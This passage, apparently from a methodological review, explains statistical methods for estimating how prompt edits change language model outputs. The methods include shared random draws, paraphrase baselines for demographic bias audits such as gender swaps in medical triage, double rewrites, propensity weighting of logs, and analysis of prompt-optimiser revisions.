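The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives more weight to changes near 0 or 1. The fall from 0.95 to 0.85 changes the log-odds by −1.21, whereas a fall from 0.55 to 0.45 changes them by only −0.40. This weighting is suitable when a wrong "no" is dangerous, since the first fall triples the chance of a "no", from 5% to 15%. For a clinic that only wants to know how many more patients would be refused an appointment, the difference in probability is easier to interpret.

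The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares whole distributions, so it also works when there are more than two possible answers. If P and Q are the model's probabilities before and after the edit, and M is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σₖ P(k) log₂(P(k)/M(k)) + ½ Σₖ Q(k) log₂(Q(k)/M(k))

where k runs over the possible answers. The result is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no answer in common. It has no sign, so opposite changes do not cancel. In the table, the average change in probability is close to zero because message 3 moved up while the other two moved down. An auditor who reported only that average would miss most of what happened, but one who reported only the divergence could not say whether women were getting fewer appointments.

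If a supplier does not reveal the model's probabilities, the auditor has to estimate them from repeated runs, which introduces error into both measures. With 20 runs of a prompt whose true P(yes) is 0.95, there is a 36% chance that every answer is yes, which makes the estimated log-odds infinite. Analysts usually add a small constant to each count to avoid this. The estimated divergence is biased upwards, because two samples from the same distribution rarely match exactly.

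### Sharing the random draws

More runs reduce the noise from sampling. The temperature controls how random the sampling is, and setting it to zero removes the noise because the model then always picks the most probable token. Toker and colleagues generated their texts this way. But the experiment then measures only the effect on the most probable output, so the change in message 1 again goes undetected.

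The experimenter can also reduce the noise by giving both versions the same random draws. As in the favourite-colour example, the sampler adds a random number to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the largest sum. The random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* includes a proof that they must have this distribution for the rule to reproduce the model's own probabilities.

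In this example, two prompts each have a single-token answer, "yes" or "no", and "yes" is correct. The probability of "yes" is 0.60 with the original prompt and 0.70 with the edited one, the same probabilities Chatzi and colleagues use to illustrate their method. In the table, the draws are 0.20 for "yes" and 0.80 for "no".

| | Original, "yes" | Original, "no" | Edited, "yes" | Edited, "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
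| Probability | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Logarithm | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| Shared draw | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Sum | −0.31 | −0.12 | −0.16 | −0.40 |

Here the original prompt produces "no" and the edited prompt produces "yes". With the original prompt, the answer is "no" whenever the draw for "no" exceeds the draw for "yes" by more than ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.41. The edit raises this threshold to ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85. The answers differ only when the gap between the draws falls between the two thresholds, as the gap of 0.60 does here. This happens 10% of the time, and each time only the edited prompt gives the correct answer.

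With independent draws, the edited prompt would do worse 18% of the time, as in the earlier example with these probabilities. The average difference is 10 points either way, but shared draws make the individual differences vary much less. With 100 runs of each version, the standard error is 3 points instead of nearly 7, and 20 runs with shared draws are as informative as 100 with independent ones. The general formula comes from Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*:

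variance with independent draws = variance with shared draws + 2 × covariance

The covariance is calculated between the two scores when they share their draws. Here the formula gives 0.45 = 0.09 + 2 × 0.18. Sharing draws helps whenever the covariance is positive, which means the same draws tend to make both answers right or both wrong.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues applied the method to pairs of models answering the same prompt. On computer science questions, it needed 40% fewer samples to compare Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters to a given accuracy. The reduction reached 75% for more similar models, but there was none for very different ones. They note that for a choice between two single-token answers, one could read the probabilities directly instead of sampling. The method is therefore more useful for longer answers.

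The formula also applies to two prompts, but these experiments do not show how large the saving would be. Once two answers differ at one token, the model computes every later token from different text, so the benefit of sharing may shrink over a long answer.

Sharing the draws leaves the average effect unchanged but can alter other statistics. In the example, the edited prompt beats the original in 28% of runs with independent draws but only 10% of runs with shared draws. When Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o judge answers in pairs, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters tied for first with a compressed copy of itself under independent draws but ranked first alone under shared draws. Researchers who count wins should therefore report whether they shared the draws.

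Two prompts can usually share random draws if the experimenter starts both runs from the same seed. But if the experimenter changes a word partway through an answer and regenerates the rest, the seed restarts the random number generator at the wrong point. Chatzi and colleagues solve this by saving the generator's state at every token.

If nobody saved the draws, they can still be partly inferred from the answer. Suppose the original prompt produced "no". The draw for "no" must then have exceeded the draw for "yes" by more than 0.41. In three quarters of such cases it exceeded it by more than 0.85, and the edited prompt would also have produced "no". In the remaining quarter, the edited prompt would have produced "yes". If the original prompt produced "yes", the edited one would certainly have done so too. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* uses this kind of inference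 to study changes to the network itself instead of the prompt. In GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B, changes aimed at gender also altered unrelated completions.

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that this inference always raises the probability of the token that the model originally produced. In the example, when the original output was "no", the edited prompt has a 75% chance of producing "no" again, compared with 30% in a fresh run. This tendency to favour the original text comes from the assumed sampling rule. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses this tendency to adjust how closely new text resembles a reference text.

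### Why more runs cannot replace more prompts

Suppose the auditor runs both versions of the 50 messages 20 times each and gets 1,000 differences. The 20 differences for one message all depend on the particulars of that message, so if the edit has an unusually large effect on it, all 20 will tend to be large. Calculating the standard error as if the 1,000 differences were independent observations would therefore be a mistake.

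Two kinds of variation are involved. The true effect differs from message to message, with a standard deviation of, say, 20 points. A single pair of runs also varies randomly around the true effect for its message, with a standard deviation of about 67 points, as in the example with independent draws. With n messages and m runs of each version, the standard error is

√((0.20² + 0.67²/m) / n)

For 50 messages with 20 runs each, this gives a standard error of 3.5 points. Mistakenly treating the 1,000 differences as independent gives 2.2 points. If the estimated effect is 5 points, the mistaken calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 9 points, which would suggest a real effect. The correct interval is about −2 to 12 points, which includes zero.

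Extra runs make the mistake worse. With 200 runs per version, the correct standard error is still 2.9 points, while the mistaken one falls to 0.7. However many times the auditor runs the same 50 messages, the correct standard error cannot fall below 2.8 points. Sharing the draws has the same limit, because it reduces only the variation between runs. Running each version once on 1,000 different messages would be better, because it takes the same number of model calls as running 50 messages 20 times each and gives a standard error of 2.2 points.

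The simplest correct method is to average the runs for each message and then calculate the standard error from the 50 averages. Another is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. *Compared to What?* applies it to flip rates by resampling prompt pairs 1,000 times, keeping each original prompt together with its edited version and its paraphrase. Prompts built from the same template raise a similar problem, because inserting 50 names into one template makes 50 prompts but provides little evidence about how the model would respond to other templates.

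All of this assumes that the 50 messages represent a larger set. If the auditor wants to know the average effect on these 50 messages alone, the variation between them is not a source of error, and the standard error is only 2.1 points. The experiment can therefore show clearly that the edit changed the model's answers to these messages, but leave it uncertain whether the edit would change the average answer to next year's messages.

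## Did the intended feature cause the change, or something else in the edit?

Suppose the clinic's auditor swaps the patient's gender in every message, and 15% of the model's answers change. Apart from random variation between runs, the edit must have caused those changes, because nothing else differed between the two versions. But the patient's gender may not have caused them, because swapping it means replacing words, and the new words may be rarer than the old ones or may alter how the model processes the rest of the sentence. The auditor has made a bundled edit, which changes the intended feature and other properties of the text at once.

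To attribute the change to gender, the auditor has to assume that the wording makes no difference. Statisticians call this assumption "treatment variation irrelevance". It is a refinement of the consistency assumption, and *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) credits it to work from 2009 by Tyler VanderWeele. The auditor can check it by changing the wording while keeping the gender the same. If the probabilities change, the assumption is false for that model, and part of the effect of the gender swap may come from its wording.

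### Comparing the edit with a paraphrase

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues build this check into the experiment. They took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, and left out any for which gender is clinically relevant. They then made two versions of each question, one that swapped every gendered term and a baseline that paraphrased a single sentence without changing the gender. The table shows how often each edit changed the answer of two models derived from DeepSeek-R1.

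| Model size | Answers changed by gender swap | Answers changed by paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.272 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 |

In the smaller model, the gender swap changed about 137 answers and the paraphrase changed about 130. An auditor who hadn't tested the paraphrases might have reported that gender affects one diagnosis in seven. In the larger model, the swap changed more answers than the paraphrase, but only by 1.4 percentage points.

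The p-value here is the share of resampled data sets in which the swap changed no more answers than the paraphrase. The two p-values imply standard errors of about 1.3 and 0.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the excess is roughly −2 to 3 points in the smaller model and 0 to 3 in the larger one. The models may therefore be equally sensitive to the swap, even though only one p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

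A fair baseline has to change about as much text as the edit under study. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 paraphrase medical messages, raising the share of tokens changed from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% on one question and from 5% to 13% on another. They therefore match each paraphrase to its edit by counting the tokens that the gender swap inserted, deleted or replaced, and dividing by the length of the original. GPT-5.2 then writes up to 50 paraphrases, with feedback after each, until one changes the same percentage to within half a percentage point. If none does, the researchers keep the closest one that doesn't exceed the target. In one message of 58 tokens, the gender swap changed one token, and the matching paraphrase changed "somewhat intense ache" to "fairly intense ache".

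For each prompt, the researchers then calculate

Δᵢ = d(original, gender-swapped) − d(original, paraphrased)

where d measures how far the model's probabilities moved, for instance the Jensen-Shannon divergence. A t-test checks whether the average of Δᵢ is above zero. Subtracting within each prompt helps because some prompts are sensitive to almost any edit. For flip rates, the researchers use the bootstrap instead.

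### A second look at medical triage

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) describes an experiment like the clinic's. Language models and clinicians read altered descriptions of patients and were asked whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should visit a clinic, and whether they needed resources such as a laboratory test. The study reported that changes in gender and style affected the models' answers more than the clinicians'.

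Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 100 descriptions with two Llama models, adding paraphrases as a baseline. They tested four edits: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain language such as "maybe", and adding colourful language such as "really" and exclamation marks. With three questions, two models and five measures of change, this made 120 tests. To limit false positives, they required a p-value below 0.05/12, about 0.004. Neither gender edit met this threshold in any test. Only five tests did, all for colourful language in the smaller model.

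The five measures describe the same answers, so the 120 tests are far from independent. The tests cover 24 combinations of edit, question and model, and the five positive results come from two of those combinations.

Every edit except removing the gender did affect at least one of the models. When the researchers compared each edit with rerunning the original prompt, 14 of the 24 combinations showed more change than random sampling would produce, including the gender swap on two of the three questions in the larger model. Twelve of the 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of this drop may come from differences between the two statistical tests. But the comparison shows how an edit can change a model's answers and still fail the test, because a paraphrase of similar size would have changed them about as much.

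The result can depend on the choice of baseline. The researchers also tried a baseline that adds a fixed sentence about a family member to the start of each description. Compared with this baseline, colourful language changed the answer to the question about managing at home 26 percentage points more often in the smaller model and 10 points more often in the larger one. However, the fixed sentence changes much less text than the style edits, which typically altered over half the tokens.

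The matched paraphrases had the same weakness to a lesser degree. For edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within half a point of their target, and the rest changed too little. A paraphrase that changes too little makes it easier for a style edit to exceed its baseline. This weakens the evidence for the colourful language result, although half of its paraphrases reached at least 97% of their targets. The gender results don't have this problem, because 196 of the 200 paraphrases matched.

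### Could the test detect a real effect?

The test might have found so little because it is insensitive. As a positive control, Yang and colleagues made the same gender swaps but asked, "Is this patient male?" The swap changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger model's, which was 84 and 96 points above the paraphrase baseline. As a negative control, they kept this question but added one year to the patient's age. In the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant excess over the paraphrase baseline, and the fifth was barely significant (p = 0.046).

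The positive control shows that the test can detect an enormous effect, but it is little evidence that the test can detect moderate ones, so the researchers simulated those. They started from the models' real log-odds and added random noise to represent the reaction to any edit. For the targeted edit, they added a second random amount to represent the effect of the feature. Over 1,000 repetitions of each setting, the test detected moderate effects reliably when it used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but hardly more often than the 5% expected from false alarms when it used flip rates. On the question about resources, the smaller model had answered yes to 99 of the 100 original descriptions, which left little room for flips.

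In the simulation, the feature was as likely to raise the log-odds of "yes" as to lower them. The simulation therefore doesn't cover an effect that pushes every answer the same way, which is what auditors usually mean by bias.

### Equal amounts of change in different directions

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 for each of four messages. A gender swap raises the log-odds of "yes" by 1 in all four. A paraphrase raises them by 1 in two messages and lowers them by 1 in the other two. In each message, both edits move the probability equally far, so every Δᵢ is zero and the test finds no excess, even though only the swap consistently raises the probability of "yes".

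The problem also arises in less extreme cases. Suppose paraphrases shift the log-odds up or down at random, with a root-mean-square size of 1, and the gender swap does the same but also lowers the log-odds of every answer by 0.5. The swap's root-mean-square size is then √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12. A test of the amount of change has to detect this 12% increase, while a test of direction has to detect an average shift of −0.5 against an average of zero for the paraphrases. An edit may therefore have an effect even if it produces no more change than its baseline, and the effect may be much larger than the excess.

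*Compared to What?* includes a test of direction, which the researchers applied to Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They asked two Qwen3 models whether each of 4,472 people was a professor or a nurse, and fitted the equation

yᵢ(gender-swapped) − yᵢ(paraphrased) = β dᵢ + noise

Here y is the log-odds of "professor", and d is +1 if the swap made the person female and −1 if it made the person male. The estimate of β was about −0.5 in both models and highly statistically significant. A shift of this size would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. But the log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so the models were almost certain about most of the biographies. The swap changed answers only slightly more often than the paraphrase did, by less than one percentage point. The bias would matter more in a task where the model is often undecided.

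The same approach found much less on Q-Pain, a set of 50 descriptions of patients in pain. Across three models, two comparisons of race and two baselines, only one of the 12 results was significant, and it was no longer significant when the baseline was a matched paraphrase.

The researchers did not use the test of direction on DiscrimEval, where it might have made the most difference. This benchmark consists of yes-or-no decisions about people in 70 scenarios. They compared 14 variations of age, race and gender with a 60-year-old white man. In the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, twice the size of the gender effect in the biographies. None of the 14 variations exceeded the paraphrase baseline on any of the five measures, but these measures don't show whether answers moved towards yes or no.

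Yang and colleagues explain that their equation suits this benchmark less well because it compares every variation with one reference profile. They also recorded the log-odds after each paraphrase, so they could have compared the average signed shifts of the two edits, but they report this average only for the demographic edits. If the paraphrases also raised the log-odds by about 1, wording would be a good explanation. If the paraphrase shifts averaged zero, the result of 0 out of 14 would have missed a consistent effect of race.

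Paraphrases can also set the baseline too high. The researchers note that a small rewording of a medical description can change the emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable. A "fairly intense" ache may even be worse than a "somewhat intense" one. The baseline then includes real effects of meaning, so the targeted edit must have a larger effect to stand out. This makes the test conservative, which is another reason not to read a null result as proof that the feature has no effect.

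*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) describes a different baseline, which uses 20 random word substitutions for each case, each the same length as the targeted swap and in the same part of the text. The targeted swap wins a case if it changes the verdict and at least one of the random substitutions does not. The researchers look for a win rate above 55%, so a swap that changed half of all verdicts would fail even if the random substitutions never changed any.

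*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) inserted "Black", "White" or the neutral word "standing" into the same inputs. Averaged over five models, F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1, rose by 0.102 with "Black" and by 0.025 with "White", but fell by 0.008 with "standing". This suggests that adding a word does not by itself explain the increases, although a single neutral word is a weak baseline.

### Unstated facts that change with the edit

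A baseline edit cannot solve every attribution problem, because the model may infer other facts from the new value even when the wording changes as little as possible. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) asked GPT-4o mini to act as a grocery store customer. They set each of 40 products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price, and changed only that number in the prompt. When they asked the model to fill in facts that the prompt had left out, a higher price led it to give a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a competing brand and a later expiry date.

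These are reasonable guesses, because a high price for one product often goes with high prices for similar ones. But measuring how a price increase affects sales requires holding the other facts fixed. The simulated customers bought most at intermediate prices, whereas about 1,000 human participants bought less as the price rose. Gui and Toubia wanted the probability of a purchase given do(price), but the model seems to have answered as if they had only observed the price. The prompt doesn't specify which they meant. As they point out, no model can correctly answer two questions that have different correct answers but share one prompt.

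Whether this is an error depends on what the experiment is meant to explain. If it is meant to explain the model's output, the assumed facts are mediators between the stated price and the answer, so the total effect of changing the price should include them. It is an error to present that total as the effect of price with everything else unchanged, or as a forecast of what people would do. Similarly, if the clinic's model assumes that women have waited longer before writing, swapping the gender also changes the assumed wait. The auditor has still measured how the model responds to the stated gender, but not how its responses would differ between a man and a woman who had waited equally long.

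One remedy is to state the missing facts in the prompt. Gui and Toubia tried this for Coca-Cola by adding that a competing drink cost $8.26. The simulated customers then bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than its competitor and refused it otherwise. Mentioning the competitor's price made it decisive, although real shoppers often don't notice it. Adding facts about the customers had mixed results. With 14 demographic facts, the average error in the predicted purchase probability was 0.225. It fell to 0.097 when the researchers added a score for how readily each person spends money, then rose to 0.193 as they added another 15 facts.

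Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model about the experiment. In the revised prompt, they explain that the price is drawn at random from a stated range and that the customer doesn't know this. This reduced the error by 1% to more than 60% across several GPT models. For GPT-4o mini, the error fell from 0.532 to 0.397, which is still large. Further training on human survey answers helped much more, reducing the error to 0.134 without the explanation and 0.113 when both the training and test prompts included it.

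The revised prompt is itself a bundled edit. It changes the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customer behaviour, and some of the improvement may come from that change. The remedy also conflicts with the recommendation in *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) that simulated participants should be unaware of the experiment. Real messages don't mention that the patient's gender was assigned at random, so if the clinic's auditor added this information, they would measure the effect in a prompt that the clinic never uses.

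Researchers can also check whether the unstated facts have changed. In *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), simulated users talked to an assistant that either praised or criticised a book. In separate branches of the conversation, the researchers asked the users about things the assistant could not have affected, such as their race or whether they had already heard of the book. Different answers in the two conditions indicate that the model is simulating different people. The researchers found such differences in several model families. Adding general facts such as region and income to the user's description sometimes increased the differences, while adding facts closely related to the topic usually reduced them. The check can only detect changes in the assumptions that the questions cover, so similar answers are weak evidence that nothing has changed.

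### Rewriting a text twice

A baseline edit measures how much change an edit would cause anyway, but it doesn't remove the unintended changes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) tries to cancel them by rewriting each text twice. The paper studies reward models, which developers use to score the quality of responses when training language models. The procedure needs only a function that turns a text into a number, so an auditor could also apply it to prompts, using the log-odds of an answer as the score.

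For a text that has the feature, a language model first rewrites it to remove the feature, with instructions to change nothing else. It then rewrites the result to restore the feature. The estimate compares the two rewrites and ignores the score of the original:

R(rewrite with the feature restored) − R(rewrite with the feature removed)

For a text without the feature, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. The estimate is again the score with the feature minus the score without it. Averaging these estimates over all the texts gives the average effect.

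Reber and colleagues tested this by estimating the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which should have no effect on its score. They added typing errors only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these, which began "It wsa great", scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great", it also corrected the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. The second rewrite restored "It" but kept the corrections, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an estimated vowel effect of −2.0, while comparing the two rewrites gives zero. Over the whole set, the estimate from single rewrites became more negative as the researchers added more errors, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero.

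The cancellation depends on two assumptions. The first is that unintended changes are equally likely in both directions. Correcting errors meets this condition, because GPT-4o does it whatever else it is changing. But suppose that making a prompt polite adds ten words and making it blunt removes them again. The polite version is then always longer, so the double rewrite's estimate of the effect of politeness includes the effect of length.

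The second assumption is that the unintended changes alter the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. Whether this holds can depend on the scale, since a change that always adds 0.5 to the log-odds adds different amounts to the probability. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average if both assumptions hold.

The correction substantially changed the estimates for real reward models. Comparing long responses with short ones suggested a much stronger preference for length than the double rewrites did, so much of that apparent preference may come from other differences between the responses. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60. The researchers had no objective measure of whether a rewrite was good enough, so they judged this by reading examples.

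### Averaging over the rest of the text

If politeness usually comes with extra length, an analyst can try to separate them statistically. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, divide each text into the feature of interest and everything else. They distinguish two effects. The natural effect compares texts with and without the feature as they normally occur, so it includes whatever tends to accompany the feature. The isolated effect uses the same mix of remaining text for both:

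isolated effect = average over r of [Y(feature present, r) − Y(feature absent, r)]

where r stands for the rest of the text and Y for the outcome. Suppose politeness raises accuracy by 4 points at any length and a long prompt raises it by 10. If 80% of polite prompts are long but only 30% of the others are, the natural effect is 4 + 10 × (0.8 − 0.3), or 9 points. The isolated effect is 4.

To estimate it, the analyst first turns the rest of each text into numbers, such as counts of different kinds of words or an embedding. One statistical model predicts the outcome from the feature and these numbers. The analyst uses it to predict each text's outcome twice, once with the feature and once without, and averages the differences. A second model estimates how likely each text is to have the feature, given the rest of the text. The analyst uses these estimates to correct the first model's errors,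 giving more weight to texts in which the feature's presence or absence is unlikely.

The difficulty lies in describing the rest of the text. A crude description leaves out things that affect the outcome. A detailed one may almost give the feature away. If certain surroundings go with politeness 99% of the time, a blunt prompt with those surroundings receives a weight of 1/0.01, or 100, and a few odd prompts can dominate the estimate. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael express this trade-off as a limit on the bias:

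bias² ≤ σ² × ν² × C_Y² × C_D²

Here σ² is the average squared error of the outcome predictions and ν² is the average squared weight. A more detailed description tends to lower σ² and raise ν². The analyst must choose C_Y and C_D, which represent how much the omitted parts of the text would add to each of the two statistical models.

The researchers first tested the method on Amazon reviews, using a constructed outcome with known effects. The estimates came closer to the true values as they increased the number of word categories describing the rest of each review from two to nine. They then used Reddit posts to compare two weight-loss drugs, with a clinical trial as the reference. Most of the estimates had the right sign, but every 95% confidence interval included zero. The method can therefore recover an effect with suitable data, but it may be too imprecise to be useful on a real collection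 of texts.

Such adjustments are still needed when researchers generate new texts. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) varied features by steering a language model's internal activity as it generated text. Other properties changed along with the intended one, so simple comparisons of the texts were badly biased, and the researchers had to adjust for those properties statistically.

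No adjustment can work if the rest of the text completely determines the feature. Suppose r records both the total length of a prompt and the length of everything except its worked examples. If the two lengths differ, the prompt must contain examples, so no prompt without examples has the same r and can serve as a comparison.

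## Can effects be estimated from prompts and results already collected?

Editing a prompt and running it again costs money, and many organisations already have records of prompts and scored answers. An analyst can try to estimate a feature's effect from these records by comparing prompts that have the feature with prompts that lack it and adjusting for other differences between them. Adjustment is needed because people and programs don't choose prompts at random, so prompts with the feature may also differ in other ways that affect the score. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a router, a program that decides which language model answers each query. If the router sends harder queries to a larger model, that model can have a lower average score even if it would do better on every query. Collecting more records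 of the same kind would make the comparison more precise but would not remove this bias.

### Three conditions

Let X be 1 if a prompt has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, let Y be the score, and let C stand for everything the analyst adjusts for, such as the type of task and the user's experience. If three conditions hold, the average effect equals

Σ P(C = c) × (E[Y | X=1, C=c] − E[Y | X=0, C=c])

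where the sum runs over the values c that C can take. In words, the analyst compares prompts with and without the feature within each group of similar records, then averages the differences over the groups.

Consistency requires the recorded score of a prompt with the feature to be the score that do(X = 1) would have produced. In a log, "has worked examples" may cover one good example or ten irrelevant ones. The estimate then averages over the mixture in the log and may not apply to the examples a user plans to add. A log can also span several versions of the model under one product name, so the same prompt could have had different chances of success in January and June.

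Overlap, or positivity, requires that both values of the feature be possible in every group of records, so that 0 < P(X=1 | C=c) < 1. Suppose a company's software adds worked examples to every legal question and to no others. Its log contains no legal questions answered without examples, so an analyst who reports the effect of examples on legal questions is extrapolating from other subjects. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) describes a subtler failure. The choice of prompt may depend on one simple thing, such as difficulty, and still vary widely at each level of difficulty. But if an analyst adjusts for hundreds of measurements of the question's text, hardly any two questions will be alike, and most records will have no close counterpart with the other value of the feature.

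The remaining condition is that there is no unmeasured confounding. Among records with the same C, the presence of the feature must be unrelated to the potential outcomes. Users break this condition if they add examples after a first attempt has failed and the log doesn't link the two attempts. *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026) gives a formula for what happens when an analyst leaves out a confounder D, such as difficulty:

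estimated effect = true effect + [Cov(X, D) / Var(X)] × (change in the average score per unit of D)

In that paper, X is the use of a mathematical concept. Hard problems make both the concept and a correct answer less likely, so the estimate is too high. In a log where hard questions tend to have long prompts, the covariance between difficulty and X, now prompt length, is positive instead of negative, and the estimated effect of length is too low. An analyst who knows how difficulty affects both X and correctness can therefore tell whether an estimate is too high or too low without measuring difficulty.

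The scores can also be misleading. Frauen and colleagues point out that annotators may skip especially difficult or lengthy answers, and that language models used as judges tend to favour long ones. If worked examples lead to longer answers and the judge favours length, part of the estimated effect on quality comes from the judge's bias.

### Weighting the records

When there are many confounders, few records agree on all of them. Analysts can instead summarise the confounders in a propensity score, e(C) = P(X=1 | C), which is the probability that a record has the feature given everything else recorded about it. They then give more weight to records whose value of the feature was unlikely. A common version of the weights is

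w = P(X=1) / e(C) for records with the feature

w = P(X=0) / (1 − e(C)) for records without it

In the earlier example log, half the prompts were long, but the share of long prompts was 20% for easy questions and 80% for hard ones.

| | Records | Correct | Weight | Records after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompt, easy question | 20 | 95% | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 | 50 |
| Long prompt, hard question | 80 | 50% | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 50 |
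| Short prompt, easy question | 80 | 90% | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 50 |
| Short prompt, hard question | 20 | 40% | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 | 50 |

After weighting, long and short prompts have the same mix of questions. Long prompts score 72.5% on average and short prompts score 65%. This 7.5-point difference matches the effect found by comparing prompts within each level of difficulty.

As with isolated effects, poor overlap lets a few records with very large weights dominate the estimate. Analysts often cap the weights, which limits this problem but leaves some confounding. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) considers systems that choose among many possible prompts. Many of those prompts will never have been used in a given situation, so there are no records of them to weight, and others will have enormous weights. The alternative is to fit a model that predicts the score, but that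 model has to extrapolate from the prompts the old system chose most often to those a new system would choose.

### Edits made by automatic prompt optimisers

Gong and Wen applied propensity weighting to records from automatic prompt optimisers, which are programs that repeatedly revise a prompt to raise its score. They collected revisions from three optimisers working with five language models on 11 benchmarks. Each record compares two consecutive prompts and gives the change in accuracy on a fixed set of questions. The main analysis uses 2,095 comparisons from the optimiser DSPy, and a partial replication uses another 17,708 from TextGrad and GEPA.

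For each of twelve features, X is 1 if the revision raised GPT-4o's score for the prompt on that feature. Only 7 of 19 expected correlations appeared in these scores, so X is a rough measure of what changed. C describes conditions before the revision, including the old prompt's length, number of examples and room for improvement, as well as the model, the benchmark and the stage of the search. Gong and Wen estimated the propensity score with logistic regression, capped the weights at 10 and compared the weighted average gains within each type of task. Weighting moved the estimates by 1.8 percentage points on average, about the size of the median estimate, so selection mattered.

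The table shows four of the features. Each number is the difference in accuracy gain, in percentage points, between revisions that raised the feature and revisions that didn't. "Multi-hop" questions require the model to combine several facts.

| Feature | Commonsense | Mathematics | Logic | Multi-hop | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant or redundant information | +3.2 | −2.1 | −2.3 | −2.7 | −6.0 |
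| Metacognition | −1.9 | −2.9 | +1.9 | −1.9 | +6.2 |
| Worked examples | 0.0 | +1.7 | −1.7 | +3.3 | −4.4 |
| Core complexity of the task | −0.9 | −3.9 | +3.9 | −1.8 | +2.1 |

With so many estimates, some will look significant by chance. Gong and Wen report that 11 of 60 tests had a p-value below 0.05, compared with about three expected if no feature had any association. Their table has only 50 results, for ten features and five task types, because it omits two of the twelve features, politeness and "germane load" (encouragement to process the task with effort). The count of 60 is probably right, because the table marks only ten results as significant, and the eleventh presumably belongs to one of the missing features.

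To limit false positives, they used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values and compares the i-th smallest with 0.05 × i/60. Only two associations remained significant, both for sequential tasks: −0.060 for irrelevant information and +0.062 for metacognition. This requires the second-smallest p-value to be at most 0.0017. With 50 tests the limit would be 0.002, so the discrepancy in the number of tests hardly affects the conclusion.

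A larger problem is that the "sequential" results come from a single benchmark, in which the model joins the last letters of a list of words. According to the paper's conclusion, all its corrected findings involve at least two benchmarks, but its own breakdown contradicts this. The two surviving associations may therefore not extend to other step-by-step tasks.

The paper's most interesting result is that some estimated effects change sign between task types. For example, adding irrelevant information was associated with better results on commonsense questions and worse results on the letter puzzle. Gong and Wen tested these reversals by leaving out one benchmark at a time, and counted 15 of 18 checks as stable. But in eight of those 15, both estimates are positive, so the sign does not reverse. The other seven support a contrast between commonsense and mathematics for irrelevant information,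 and one between mathematics and the letter puzzle for worked examples.

They also repeated the analysis with features that a program computes directly from the text. Words about reasoning were associated with a gain of 6.4 points on the letter puzzle and 3.9 points in the records from the other two optimisers, which agrees with the result for metacognition. Word count, their stand-in for irrelevant information, was associated with a gain of 9.7 points on the puzzle, whereas irrelevant information was associated with a loss in the original analysis. Extra words aren't necessarily irrelevant, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it doesn't confirm it either. The sample sizes also raise doubts, because the appendix assigns 2,088 comparisons to three of the benchmarks, which would leave only seven of the 2,095 for all the others.

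### Why Gong and Wen do not call the results causal

Gong and Wen call their estimates adjusted associations because they doubt that C contains every confounder. In a separate analysis of inserted phrases, reminders such as "make sure to" were associated with a loss of 10.3 points in mathematics, and this result also survived correction. The reminders may do harm, or they may only be a sign that the search was already going badly, since optimisers tend to insert them after a prompt fails. Prompts that do well, by contrast, last into later stages and are more likely to receive complex additions.

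Sensitivity analysis, which Frauen and colleagues recommend for such cases, estimates how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain a result. Suppose a confounder adds 20 points to the gain from a revision. To explain the whole 6.2-point association for metacognition, it would have to be 31 percentage points more common among revisions that raised metacognition than among the others, because 0.31 × 20 = 6.2. That would be a strong confounder, but a much weaker one could explain part of the association.

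Consistency is doubtful too, because optimisers change several features at once. About a quarter of the revisions added both a reminder and step-by-step wording. The estimate for one feature therefore includes the effects of the features that usually changed with it.

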